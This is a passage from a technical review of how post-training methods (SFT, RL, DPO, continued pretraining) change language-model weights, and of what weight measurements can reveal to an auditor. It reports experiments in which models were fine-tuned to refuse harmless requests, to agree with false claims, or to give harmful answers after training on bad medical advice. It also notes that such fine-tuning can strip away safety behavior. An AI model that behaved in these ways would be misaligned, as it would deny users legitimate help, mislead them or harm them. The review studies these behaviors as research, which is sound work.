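The specialists have huge updates and probably learned a lot about programming and mathematics that their base models lacked. This doesn't confirm that new knowledge requires large changes, because update size also varies widely among the chat models. Relative to its weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B's update is over six times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B's, although the same developer released both as general assistants. Stable rank is no more consistent, since the code specialist's update is more concentrated than the chat model's at 0.5 billion parameters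 but less concentrated at 1.5 billion.

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared 29 training stages in 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. SFT changed the weights by 0.6% to 29%, while DPO or RL after SFT changed them by 0.03% to 0.7%. These ranges barely overlap, but a developer could remove the difference by changing the learning rate, so the size of a change doesn't reliably show which kind of stage produced it.

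### Why size follows the learning rate and the number of steps

The Adam optimizer divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whether its gradients are large or small. In a model with N weights, one step is about η√N long. If successive steps point in unrelated directions, the weights end up about η√(NT) from where they started after T steps.

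Altaf lowered the learning rate gradually to zero along a cosine curve, which reduces this distance by a factor of about 0.61:

‖ΔW‖ ≈ 0.61 · η · √(NT)

The attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B have about 358 million weights. The table compares the formula with the updates that Altaf measured in the matched runs.

| Training data | Learning rate | Steps | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
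| Instructions | 0.00002 | 1,840 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Python code | 0.00002 | 680 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.00002 | 1,910 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.00002 | 1,920 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 0.000005 | 570 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula uses no information about the data, yet its predictions are within about 20% of every measurement. It also accounts for the small DPO update, so explaining that update doesn't require assuming that preference training teaches little.

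The formula is less accurate on SmolLM2-360M, where it gives 9.3 for the instruction run, compared with a measured 14.9. Steps that partly agree in direction move the weights further than unrelated steps, and the low stable rank of SmolLM2's updates suggests that its steps agreed more. The data can affect the size of an update in this way, but on Qwen the effect was at most about 20%, while the lower learning rate and shorter run made the DPO update about seven times smaller than the instruction update.

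Developers usually run RL at much lower learning rates than SFT, and continued pretraining usually takes many more steps than either. These habits alone would produce most of the pattern in released models.

### Continued pretraining and SFT in Tibetan

In *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025) measured two successive training stages of Qwen2.5-3B. The first, meant to add knowledge of Tibetan, continued pretraining on 200,000 Tibetan texts. The second, meant to teach tasks, used SFT on 50,000 examples, mostly Tibetan instructions and translations into Tibetan.

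The norm of the weight change averaged 2.29 per component in continued pretraining and 0.358 in SFT, about a sixth as much. The training settings predict a gap of about this size. The learning rate was five times higher in pretraining. If each text counted as one example, pretraining also took twice as many steps, about 1,560 compared with 780. The formula multiplies the learning-rate ratio by the square root of the step ratio, which gives 5 × √2, or about 7.1, close to the measured ratio of 6.4.

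The smaller update, SFT, also improved translation more. The Chinese-to-Tibetan BLEU score rose from 0.046 to 0.121 after continued pretraining, then to 0.261 after SFT, which included translation examples.

Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of nearly 1.0 between the changes in continued pretraining and SFT across 435 components. They concluded that SFT works in the same subspace and consolidates what the model learned during continued pretraining. But they correlated the sizes of the changes, one number per component, which don't show whether the changes were in the same direction.

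There are two simpler explanations for the correlation. The first is component size, which ranges from vectors of a few hundred numbers to an embedding matrix of over 300 million. If every weight moved by the same amount, the norm of a component's change would grow with the square root of its number of weights, so the embedding matrix would change about a thousand times as much as the smallest vectors in both stages. This could also explain why the researchers found the largest changes in the embedding and output matrices.

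The second is a shared component. If the researchers measured the SFT model's change from the original base model, that change includes the entire change from continued pretraining. The correlation would then be exactly 1 if SFT had changed no weights.

Their averages give a rough check of whether SFT moved the weights further in the same direction as continued pretraining. If it had, the total change from the base model would average 2.29 + 0.358, or 2.65. If the two changes were at right angles, it would average about √(2.29² + 0.358²), or 2.32. The measured average is 2.33, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.03 between the two changes. SFT therefore did not keep moving the weights in the same direction, though it may well have relied on the Tibetan that the model had learned.

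### Does an unchanged rank mean that post-training is superficial?

*Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of the superficial alignment hypothesis in released Llama and Qwen3 models. The researchers computed the effective rank of each full weight matrix W before and after post-training. The rank stayed almost the same, at about 85% of the maximum, and they concluded that post-training is superficial.

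Altaf reproduced the measurement and found that post-training changed the effective rank of Qwen3-0.6B's matrices by only 0.13%. As a control, Altaf replaced the real update to each matrix with random numbers scaled to the same norm, then tested the resulting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In another version, Altaf kept the real update's singular values but gave them random directions.

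| Model | GSM8K | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | none |
| Base with a random update | 4.1–4.8% | 0.50% |
| Base with the real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Chat version, which has the real update | 64.5% | 0.13% |

The random updates ruined the model but left the effective rank nearly unchanged, so a stable effective rank can't show whether a change was superficial or deep. In all seven pairs of base and chat models that Altaf tested, the real update changed the effective rank less than a random update of the same size, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8. Post-training therefore has a recognizable structure, but detecting it requires a comparison with random updates.

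The update in the third row of the table has the same singular values as the real one but different directions. Its norm, stable rank, effective rank and threshold count are therefore the same too, so weight signatures based on size or rank can't distinguish the two updates. Because their directions differ, the real update produces a working assistant, while the other produces a model that fails at school mathematics.

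Altaf ran this test on only one model and one benchmark. Many of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit, which could have exaggerated the drop in accuracy. Even among the answers they finished, only 7–8% were right, compared with 63% for the base model.

Wu and colleagues also edited models by keeping the strongest directions of the update, up to its effective rank, and weakening the rest. For Qwen3-8B, they reported that the strongest directions held 98.8% of the update's energy, so the edit changed very little. They reported that the edit raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 23.7% to 28.8%. Altaf's version of the test gave 25.9% before the edit and 26.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error. The edit made no difference on GSM8K.

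Other measures of W have the same weakness. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a power law to each matrix's singular values, with an exponent that describes how quickly they fall off, and compares how this exponent varies across the layers of two models. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Two Chinese-language versions scored 0.97, as did a copy with strong random noise added.

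Later training hardly changes the shape of W, so the measure can identify a model's parent. Zhang and colleagues used it to match 128 derived models to their base models with 98.4% accuracy. The same stability makes it a poor guide to what a model learned from that later training.

### Why RL updates look sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed only 5–30% of a model's weights, while SFT changed most of them. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter, bit-for-bit count and also found that RL changed fewer weights, leaving 36–92% unchanged compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. One of their comparisons is close to a controlled test because another research group had trained the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics with both methods. In that comparison, SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%.

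Much of this sparsity comes from bf16 rounding, which hides changes that are small relative to the weight. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and also when Shenfeld and colleagues stored the weights in 32-bit format.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Verl, a common RL training program, keeps its optimizer state and accumulates gradients in 32-bit format, so small steps are not simply lost. The changes also fell in similar places in different runs. They compared five RL models that other groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they measured overlap as the number of weights both runs had changed, divided by the number at least one had changed. In a middle layer, the overlap averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for changes at random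 places. The changes formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix.

Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. A small change is less likely to be rounded away when the weight is small, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Either way, the pattern depends on the base model. An auditor who finds that RL changed certain rows of a matrix learns little about the content of the training, because runs on mathematics, code and logic puzzles changed many of the same weights.

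The length of training also affects how many weights stay unchanged. In two of the five models, 36–38% of the weights were unchanged. Both were trained on a broad mixture of tasks, one of them for over 3,000 steps. In the other three models, 46–54% of the weights were unchanged.

Rounding can make the same update look both sparse and nearly full-rank. In OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the weights did not change during DPO and 52% did not change during RL, but by the threshold count, both updates used over 90% of the possible directions. Altaf simulated the rounding errors in the two checkpoints and found that only 13% of the directions in the DPO update, and 3% in the RL update, were stronger than the strongest direction that rounding could create. Most of the directions in that count may therefore come from rounding. The updates' low stable ranks are also weak evidence about preference training or RL,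 and Altaf draws no conclusion from them.

### Do SFT and RL use different directions?

Zhu and colleagues explain RL updates in three steps. First, each update can change the model's output probabilities only slightly because the model learns from its own recent answers. Second, the structure of the pretrained weight matrix W steers these small changes away from W's strongest singular directions, where a change would disturb the model most. Third, bf16 rounding hides the smallest changes. In their account, SFT instead alters the strongest directions and distorts the singular values of W.

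Qi and colleagues tested this kind of claim on a wider range of models. They described each update in terms of the base matrix's own singular directions. If U₀ and V₀ contain the output and input directions of the original W, the update becomes

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The original matrix connects each input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. A number on the diagonal of P makes an existing connection stronger or weaker. A number off the diagonal connects an input direction to a different output direction. If W is not square, part of the update may lie outside these directions.

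If SFT mainly distorted singular values, the diagonal should hold much of each update's energy. In nine of the 11 SFT updates, it held at most 1.1%, about as little as in RL. A random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would put about 0.02% there. The diagonal held 20% and 15% in the other two SFT updates, which came from models trained heavily on reasoning examples. Those models are two of the three SFT models that Zhu and colleagues used to compare sparsity, so their description of SFT may fit intensive training on reasoning examples better than SFT in general.

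The size of the updates could explain more of the disagreement. The largest SFT update, at 29% of the weights, shifted singular values by up to 8.6% of the largest one, averaged over matrices. Most RL updates shifted them by less than 0.04%, but those updates were also tiny. Qwen2.5-Math-7B allows a fairer comparison because one group trained it with both SFT and RAFT, a method that Qi and colleagues count as RL. The two updates were nearly equal in size, and the large gap between SFT and RL almost disappeared. The SFT update was 0.6% of the weights and shifted singular values by 0.04%, while the RAFT update was 0.5% of the weights and shifted them by 0.02%.

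Stable rank did not separate the methods either. In the same Qwen model, the SFT update had a stable rank of 10.7, and an update from PPO, another RL algorithm, had 29.8. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, SFT had the higher stable rank, at 382 compared with 28 for RL from the same base. Relative to the weights, the MiMo SFT update was about 30 times larger than the Qwen one. Across the 11 SFT updates, larger ones generally had higher stable ranks, which fits Altaf's finding that longer training on code raised the stable rank.

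Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, disagree with Zhu's group more directly. They trained a Llama and a Qwen model on a card game about combining four numbers to make 24, first with SFT and then with RL. The singular values barely changed in either stage. The singular directions with the largest values rotated by 25 to 30 degrees, and those with the smallest rotated by nearly 90 degrees. The rotation curves for SFT and RL were almost identical.

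This evidence that the two methods act alike has several weaknesses. If the researchers measured both rotations from the original model, the RL curve includes the changes SFT had already made. Any small disturbance would also produce large rotations among weak directions, because those directions have nearly equal singular values and mix easily. The study includes no random update for comparison. It also covers only one game, and the draft still contains notes for unfinished work.

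Two updates can rotate the singular directions by equal angles but in different ways. Qi and colleagues compared the off-diagonal parts of P for SFT and for the RL or DPO that followed it. The cosines between them were all below 0.008, so the second stage hardly continued the movement of the first. In six of 12 cases, the cosine was slightly but clearly negative. These six cases are consistent with Jin and colleagues' suggestion that RL partly reverses what SFT does to the singular directions, though the reversal is very small.

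When different groups independently trained the same base model, the cosines were mostly between 0.003 and 0.146. Pairs of RL updates were no more alike than pairs with one SFT and one RL update.

### Two updates that looked identical

Qi and colleagues found unusually similar updates in the SFT and RL versions of UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The two updates were almost equal in size and had a cosine similarity of 0.982. The developers had trained both versions on matched data, so Qi and colleagues concluded that the choice between SFT and RL has almost no effect on an update's direction when data and computation are the same.

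A more likely explanation is that Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong base model. They used Qwen3-14B, which has already gone through post-training. Zhu and colleagues list the earlier Qwen3-14B-Base as the parent of both models, and they found that 68.3% of the RL model's weights were identical to that base model's. So many exact matches would be very unlikely if the RL model had started from Qwen3-14B. Both supposed updates therefore probably contain the same large component, the difference between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-14B-Base.

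The reported sizes fit this explanation. The SFT update was 8.4% of the weights and the RL update was 8.25%. If the RL model hardly moved from its true parent, almost all of the 8.25% is the shared component. If SFT's own change was also at right angles to that component, the cosine would be 8.25/8.4, or 0.982, which matches the reported value.

A similar mistake may explain another outlier. Qi and colleagues report an 8.1% update for a web research agent supposedly trained with RL directly from Qwen3-8B-Base. Most other RL updates from a base model were 0.5% or less. Altaf measured 8.4% for all of Qwen3-8B's post-training, so the agent may have started from the chat version. Altaf also found a mismatched base checkpoint in OLMo 2.

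### A signature of the method is not a signature of the content

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the clearest difference between SFT and RL, and identified its cause, in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, using four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005, and tracked the effective rank of the update during training. They computed effective rank from squared singular values, which gives strong directions more weight than the usual version does.

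With GRPO, the effective rank fell throughout training at every learning rate. With SFT, it fell at the lowest and highest learning rates, but at intermediate ones it began to rise after about 25 steps. For models that improved with SFT, these intermediate rates gave the best results.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into GRPO one change at a time:

- SFT trains on reference answers.
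- Rejection sampling trains on the model's own correct answers.
- Rejection sampling with a baseline uses the same set of generated answers but subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
- GRPO also generates new answers as the model changes, and adds a few other refinements.

Rejection sampling behaved like SFT, and adding the baseline made it behave like GRPO. So the difference between SFT and GRPO did not come from who wrote the answers or from generating them during training.

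Suppose that one of four answers to a problem is correct. Without the baseline, the correct answer has a weight of 1 and the others have 0. With it, the weights are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, which add up to zero. Now write the gradient for answer i as g + hᵢ, where g is the part common to all four answers, such as their shared format, and hᵢ is specific to one. With rewards rᵢ and average r̄, the total is

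Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(g + hᵢ) = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)hᵢ

The part the answers share cancels, leaving only the contrasts between them. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, this cancellation also weakens the gradient noise that would otherwise spread the update over more directions, so the update's energy becomes more concentrated.

Subtracting the baseline gives incorrect answers negative weights instead of none, which means the model trains on them too. Because both versions used the same problems and generated answers, and neither contained a set of new facts, the change in effective rank reflects how the training procedure weighted the answers. The experiments covered only mathematics and LoRA adapters, so the same contrast may not appear in full fine-tuning.

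None of these comparisons of SFT and RL tested whether either stage taught the model new facts. Most used mathematics or reasoning, where both methods may improve how a model uses what it already knows. SFT can also teach facts, a tone of voice or a format, depending on its examples. Altaf found no distinctive shape for instruction tuning when the amount of training was similar.

Identifying the training method can still help an auditor indirectly. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO stored none of the planted secrets, while SFT stored most of the information in them. Strong evidence that a stage used only RL would therefore make it less likely that the stage taught the model many arbitrary new facts. Signs of SFT, such as low concentration or dense changes, don't show whether a stage added knowledge or changed behavior, because SFT could have taught the model a thousand account numbers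 or a thousand polite replies.

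## Freezing, restoring and swapping parts of a fine-tuned model

Measuring an update shows how two models' weights differ, but not which differences matter. Researchers can test that directly by freezing some matrices during training, or by undoing, deleting or swapping parts of the update afterwards, and then checking what the model can still do. In one such test, a model that could change only its attention matrices learned to answer questions but picked up almost no new facts. This apparent division between behavior and knowledge, which an auditor would hope to find in ΔW, depends on restricting training to those matrices. After ordinary training, attention matrices also help to recall new facts. The results of other tests of this kind depend mainly on the size of the update or the training settings.

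### Training only some of the matrices

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but let only some of the matrices change. The table shows how many unknown facts each version learned and how well it answered known facts from inside and outside the training set.

| Matrices trained | Unknown facts learned | Known facts, in training | Known facts, held out |
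|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (all four) | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP, down only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP, gate and up only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| MLP (all three) | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention matrices taught the model the question-and-answer format and left old facts almost intact. Training only the MLP matrices gave nearly the same result as training everything, including the forgetting described earlier. According to one appendix of the paper, training the whole attention block does not prevent forgetting, but the table in the next appendix contradicts this.

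The attention matrices learned little even though they had enough capacity for all the facts. They contain about 154 million weights in this model, so storing the 8,000 unknown facts would take only about a thousandth of a bit per weight. Tan and colleagues' attention adapters stored random data at hundreds of times that rate. The attention-only model therefore probably failed to learn the facts because they are hard to store there by gradient descent, at least with these settings. All the runs used one learning rate, which Kaplan and colleagues had chosen based on how fast the model learned unknown facts and how much it hallucinated. A higher rate or longer training might have changed the result.

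The MLP rows also give a reason not to read the table as a map of where facts are. Training only the gate and up matrices taught the model 24% of the unknown facts, training only down taught it 9%, and training all three taught it 94%. If each matrix held its own share of the facts, the first two figures should add up to roughly the third. Freezing one matrix apparently makes learning in the others much slower.

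Kaplan and colleagues also tried attention-only training on the Alpaca instructions. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 86.0% of questions about held-out known facts, compared with 79.5% after ordinary SFT. A judge model preferred its answers to the reference answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and about 39% for the base model. Both gaps between the attention-only model and ordinary SFT are small. The 6.5-point gap on the fact test is about 15 of 229 questions, and the attention-only model had reached 50.3% on the preference test two epochs earlier. The fact test covered only facts the base model could already recall, so it doesn't show whether freezing the MLP matrices kept Alpaca's new facts out.

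These results give developers a practical way to teach a format while adding few facts. An auditor who found that only the attention matrices had changed would have some reason to expect little new knowledge. But most fine-tuning changes both kinds of matrix, and the experiment doesn't show how learning is divided between them when neither is frozen.

### Swapping weights after ordinary training

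Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models (Gemma 1.1, Llama 3, GPT2-XL and Pythia 2.8B) on 1,000 invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which film, each worded in about ten ways. They then gave the original model a sentence that named one actor and ended just before the co-star's name. As the model processed the sentence, they replaced chosen matrices with the fine-tuned versions, but only at chosen tokens. A prediction counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens.

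The fine-tuned weights mattered at two places in the sentence, the first actor's name and the last token. When the researchers used the fine-tuned weights only there, the model did almost as well as the fully fine-tuned one. When they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere else, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model could therefore attach the new fact to the actor's name while processing the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering. In some models and sentences, one of these routes was enough by itself.

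To find out which matrices performed the lookup, Nief and colleagues needed a model that could do the task but hadn't learned the fact. They used a known weakness of language models: a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't complete "B starred with". They trained one model on each pair of actors in a single order and another on both orders. They then tested the order that only the second model had been trained on, and moved matrices from the second model into the first at the last token.

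In Gemma and Llama, the attention output matrix and the MLP matrices were nearly enough to transfer the fact, and most of the effect came from those in the last quarter of the layers. Moving the MLP matrices without the attention output matrix reduced accuracy by 29%. The remaining attention matrices made little difference, because both models had already learned the task.

This partly agrees with the freezing experiment, since most of the attention block again mattered for the task rather than the individual fact. The attention output matrix is the exception. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only that matrix, the model learned 0.6% of the unknown facts, but after unconstrained training the same kind of matrix was important for recalling them. A matrix that can't learn a fact alone may still contribute to learning it when the others can change too. The two groups used different models and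 data, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nief and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that edits to single facts can succeed in many places in a model, so success in one place doesn't show that the fact was there originally.

The importance of each route varied by model. The last-token lookup was much weaker in GPT2-XL and Pythia than in Gemma and Llama. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model was, with five rewordings of each article. Swapping in the fine-tuned weights at the same two places in the sentence nearly reproduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but swapping them in at either place alone was less effective.

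Grafting shows which fine-tuned matrices a model needs to answer a test question. It doesn't show where ΔW is largest, and researchers must already know which fact to ask about.

### Restoring the weights that changed most

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, restored some of a fine-tuned model's weights to their values from before fine-tuning. They first sorted factual questions into five groups by how often the base model answered correctly in 210 attempts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group. Each copy trained on its examples once, in batches of eight, so 240 examples took 30 steps and 1,920 examples took 240 steps.

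More training data often made the models less accurate. When LLaMA-3-8B was trained on facts it had never answered correctly, its test accuracy was about 9 points lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. The paper's headline figure of 14% compares different kinds of data, 1,920 examples of unknown facts and 240 of partly known ones. But in the models that the researchers used for restoration, training on the best-known facts gave slightly higher accuracy with more data (55.2%) than with less (54.0%).

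Ye and colleagues then ranked the weights by how much each had changed. The top 1% accounted for about 71% of the total change, which seems to suggest that fine-tuning works through a small set of weights. But they measured relative change, dividing each weight's movement by its original size:

r = |after − before| / |before|

If one weight moves from 0.00001 to 0.00011 and another from 0.1 to 0.1001, both move by 0.0001, but their relative changes are 10 and 0.001. Weights that start near zero therefore dominate the total relative change.

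A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the original weights follow a bell curve around zero and training moves every weight by the same amount. If the smallest weights are a ten-millionth of the typical size, the top 1% of weights by relative change account for 73% of the total relative change, and the top 20% account for 91%. If the smallest are a millionth of the typical size, the figures are 68% and 90%. Ye and colleagues measured about 71% and 92%, so a uniform update could have produced nearly the same concentration.

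This also explains why the concentration hardly depends on what the models learned. Across all five groups of facts and both dataset sizes, the share of the top 1% stayed between 70.6% and 71.1%. The location of the most-changed weights is just as uninformative, because about 80.5% of them were in MLP matrices, close to the 80.8% of all attention and MLP weights that those matrices contain.

Restoring the most-changed weights did affect the models differently. The table shows test accuracy for models trained on 1,920 examples.

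| Correct attempts before training | Nothing restored | 20% restored | 40% restored | 60% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 1.5% |
| Up to 25% | 52.4% | 58.3% | 22.1% | 1.1% |
| 25–50% | 58.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| 50–75% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Over 75% | 55.2% | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

Every model improved when the researchers restored 20% of its weights, and the one trained on unknown facts improved most, by 9.85 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the updates in SFT add nothing to a model's knowledge. That figure relies on relative change. If training moved all weights about equally, restoring 20% undid only about a fifth of the update's energy. The gain may come from undoing part of a harmful update. Only a control that restored a random 20% could show whether the choice of weights mattered.

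The accuracy gained by restoring weights came from knowledge the model had before fine-tuning. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, the model could answer 16.6% of them, or about 318. Restoring 20% of its weights lowered this to 15.2%, a loss of about 27 facts, while accuracy on the test questions rose by almost 10 points. In the other four groups, restoration also raised accuracy on the training questions. Training on unknown facts therefore added little knowledge, and it damaged more existing knowledge than it added.

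An auditor couldn't tell a model trained on unknown facts from one trained on the best-known facts by checking whether it survived restoration. With 1,920 examples, both models survived a 40% restoration, while two of the three groups in between collapsed. The model trained on unknown facts also survived with the other dataset size.

The collapse at 60% probably reflects lost formatting rather than lost facts. Restoring all the weights would recover the base model and its original knowledge, so restoring weights can't in itself erase old facts. The models had learned to give a short answer in a particular question template, and a partly restored model may no longer do so. Ye and colleagues also restored four layers at a time in models trained on 240 examples. Restoring the lowest four reduced accuracy to between 3% and 22% in four of the five models, while restoring any four middle layers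 had little effect. This suggests that the lowest layers were essential for using the template.

### Deleting and compressing the update

Older research tested how much of an update a model can do without. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE, which sets a random share p of the entries in ΔW to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). In models fine-tuned for instructions, mathematics or code, DARE could delete 90% of the update with little loss of performance. A 70-billion-parameter mathematics model still performed well after losing 99% of its update, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did not.

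The multiplication keeps the average effect of the update the same. Suppose an entry has the value δ. After DARE, it is zero with probability p and δ/(1 − p) otherwise, so its average is still δ and its variance is δ²·p/(1 − p). Over a whole matrix, DARE adds random noise with a norm of about

√(p/(1 − p)) · ‖ΔW‖

Deleting 90% of the entries adds noise three times as large as the update. If the update is 1% of the size of the weights, the noise is 3% of their size, and a large model can usually average it out. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) similarly argues that, with so many parameters, the effects of random deletions on the loss nearly cancel, whatever the dataset. By this reasoning, surviving DARE indicates that an update is small and spread over many weights, but doesn't show what the model learned from it.

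One of Yu and colleagues' experiments appears to separate SFT from continued pretraining. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a programming model made by SFT from a version of Code Llama. Meta had made Code Llama by continuing Llama 2's pretraining on 500 billion tokens, mostly of code. The update from Code Llama to WizardCoder contains only the SFT, and DARE could delete most of it. The update from Llama 2 to WizardCoder also contains the continued pretraining, and deleting just 10% of it reduced the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero.

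Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the update's size, and the formula supports this explanation. Entries in the SFT update were usually below 0.0002, so deleting 90% of them adds noise of at most about 0.0006 per weight. Entries in the larger update were often above 0.01, so deleting just 10% adds noise of about 0.003, at least five times as much. Altaf's random updates had ruined a model in a similar way. DARE might therefore work after continued pretraining with a very low learning rate and fail after a very long SFT stage.

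They nevertheless concluded that SFT unlocks abilities rather than adding them, partly because deleting 10% of a fine-tuned model's weights, rather than deleting part of its update, also ruined its performance. In WizardMath-13B, this reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 64.2% to 0.4%. But deleting 10% of the weights adds noise a third as large as the weights, which would damage almost any model, whether its knowledge came from pretraining or from SFT.

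Two compression methods from 2024 have the same limitation. BitDelta stores one bit for each entry in ΔW, its sign, plus one scale per matrix. If the entries follow a bell curve, the compressed update has a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original, so it preserves most of the update even though it discards differences in magnitude within each matrix. Delta-CoMe uses more bits for the strongest singular directions than for the weak ones. Even one bit per weight leaves room for thousands of facts, so a model can perform well after compression even if fine-tuning added a lot of knowledge.

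None of DARE's tests covered facts that SFT had introduced. But when Tang and colleagues reduced their updates to eight directions per matrix, the fact update kept more of its benefit than the medical or SQL update. If tolerance of deletion were a sign of superficial training, the fact training would have seemed the most superficial of the three.

### Changing only the output matrix

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines superficial knowledge by its location in the model. The researchers froze every transformer layer of a base model and trained only an addition to the output matrix, which scores the possible next tokens. They trained this addition to match the next-token probabilities of the chat version of the same model. It could change which tokens the model preferred, but not how the layers below processed the text.

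| Llama 2 model | Harmful answers | School mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B, new output matrix | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B, base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B, new output matrix | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B, chat version | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output matrix was enough for safety, but in mathematics it produced only 53% of the chat model's gain at 7 billion parameters and 62% at 13 billion. Much of that gain came from a change in style, as the model began to work through problems in steps instead of guessing an answer at once. In one example, it correctly calculated the cost of each of three kinds of pastry, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694. The researchers suggest that this kind of reasoning requires changes in the layers below.

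The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer. The new output matrix could reproduce the chat model's behavior almost perfectly there, but less well later in the answer. This suggests that the opening words account for much of what looks like a large behavioral change.

As with freezing, the result shows where a change can be made rather than where Meta's training made it. The chat models' own updates extended through all the layers. The new output matrix was also trained on the chat model's answers to questions from the same four test collections, which may have raised its scores. A change in the output matrix could also contain facts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the matrix has about 131 million weights and could learn to link the internal state for a particular question to a particular answer. The experiment included no new facts, so it didn't test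 this.

The researchers also built a version that adjusts the model's output scores using only the highest of those scores. After fine-tuning had destroyed a chat model's safety training, this add-on cut harmful answers from 96% to 8% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by one point. The repair did not change the fine-tuned model's weights, so safety behavior can disappear and return without any change in the layers an auditor would examine.

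### Moving behavior through the cache

A transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in each attention layer. Later tokens read from this KV cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) used the cache to separate two possible effects of the weights altered by fine-tuning, a change in how the model reads the prompt and a change in how it produces the answer.

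They trained LoRA adapters for 12 tasks on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Then they let the fine-tuned model read the prompt and gave its cache to the base model, which wrote the answer with its original weights. They also did the reverse. The tasks fell into three groups:

- conventions, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests
- dispositions, such as agreeing with false claims, or giving harmful answers on any subject after training on bad medical advice
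- capabilities, such as extracting data into a fixed format or converting Hungarian spelling into phonetic symbols

Conventions usually transferred to the base model when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Dispositions did too, but often only if the cache included the last token of the prompt or the answer itself. For example, a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave harmful answers 7.2% of the time, and the base model's rate rose from zero to 4.8% when it used that model's full cache. Capabilities mostly did not transfer, although the phonetic tasks were a partial exception. When fine-tuned models used the base model's cache, they lost most of their conventions and dispositions but generally kept their capabilities.

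The effect came mainly from a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt and in the template around the user's message. These tokens were identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning adds a kind of steering signal to them, which activates behavior the base model can already produce. If so, much of what their adapters did would count as changing behavior in a fairly strict sense.

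However, the result depends on the training settings, even when the trained behavior is the same. A model trained to answer in German, using an adapter and a learning rate of 0.00001, stopped doing so when it read the base model's cache. With an adapter trained at 0.0002, 86% of answers were still in German. With full fine-tuning at 0.00001, about 60% were, so the training method matters as well as the learning rate. Adapter rank mattered only at a higher learning rate, where the share of German answers rose from 10–17% at ranks up to 8 to 65% at rank 512.

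Transfer from the fine-tuned to the base model was more stable. With LoRA, German transferred through the cache at every learning rate for which Loos and Eberle had a complete run, while data extraction never transferred, even at a learning rate of 0.0001. With full fine-tuning, the transfer of German also fell at the highest learning rates, to 21%.

None of the 12 tasks taught new facts, but Nief and colleagues' experiment suggests how facts would behave. When they used the fine-tuned weights only for the actor's name, later tokens still attended to the keys and values those weights had produced, as in cache patching. In some models, this was enough to produce the new fact with the original weights on the later tokens, and the effect seemed strongest in GPT2-XL. In Gemma and Llama, the last-token lookup was stronger, and it needs the fine-tuned weights when the model answers. A new fact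 could therefore transfer with the cache in one model, as a convention does, but depend on the fine-tuned weights in another, as a capability does.

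## Scaling, adding and transplanting whole updates

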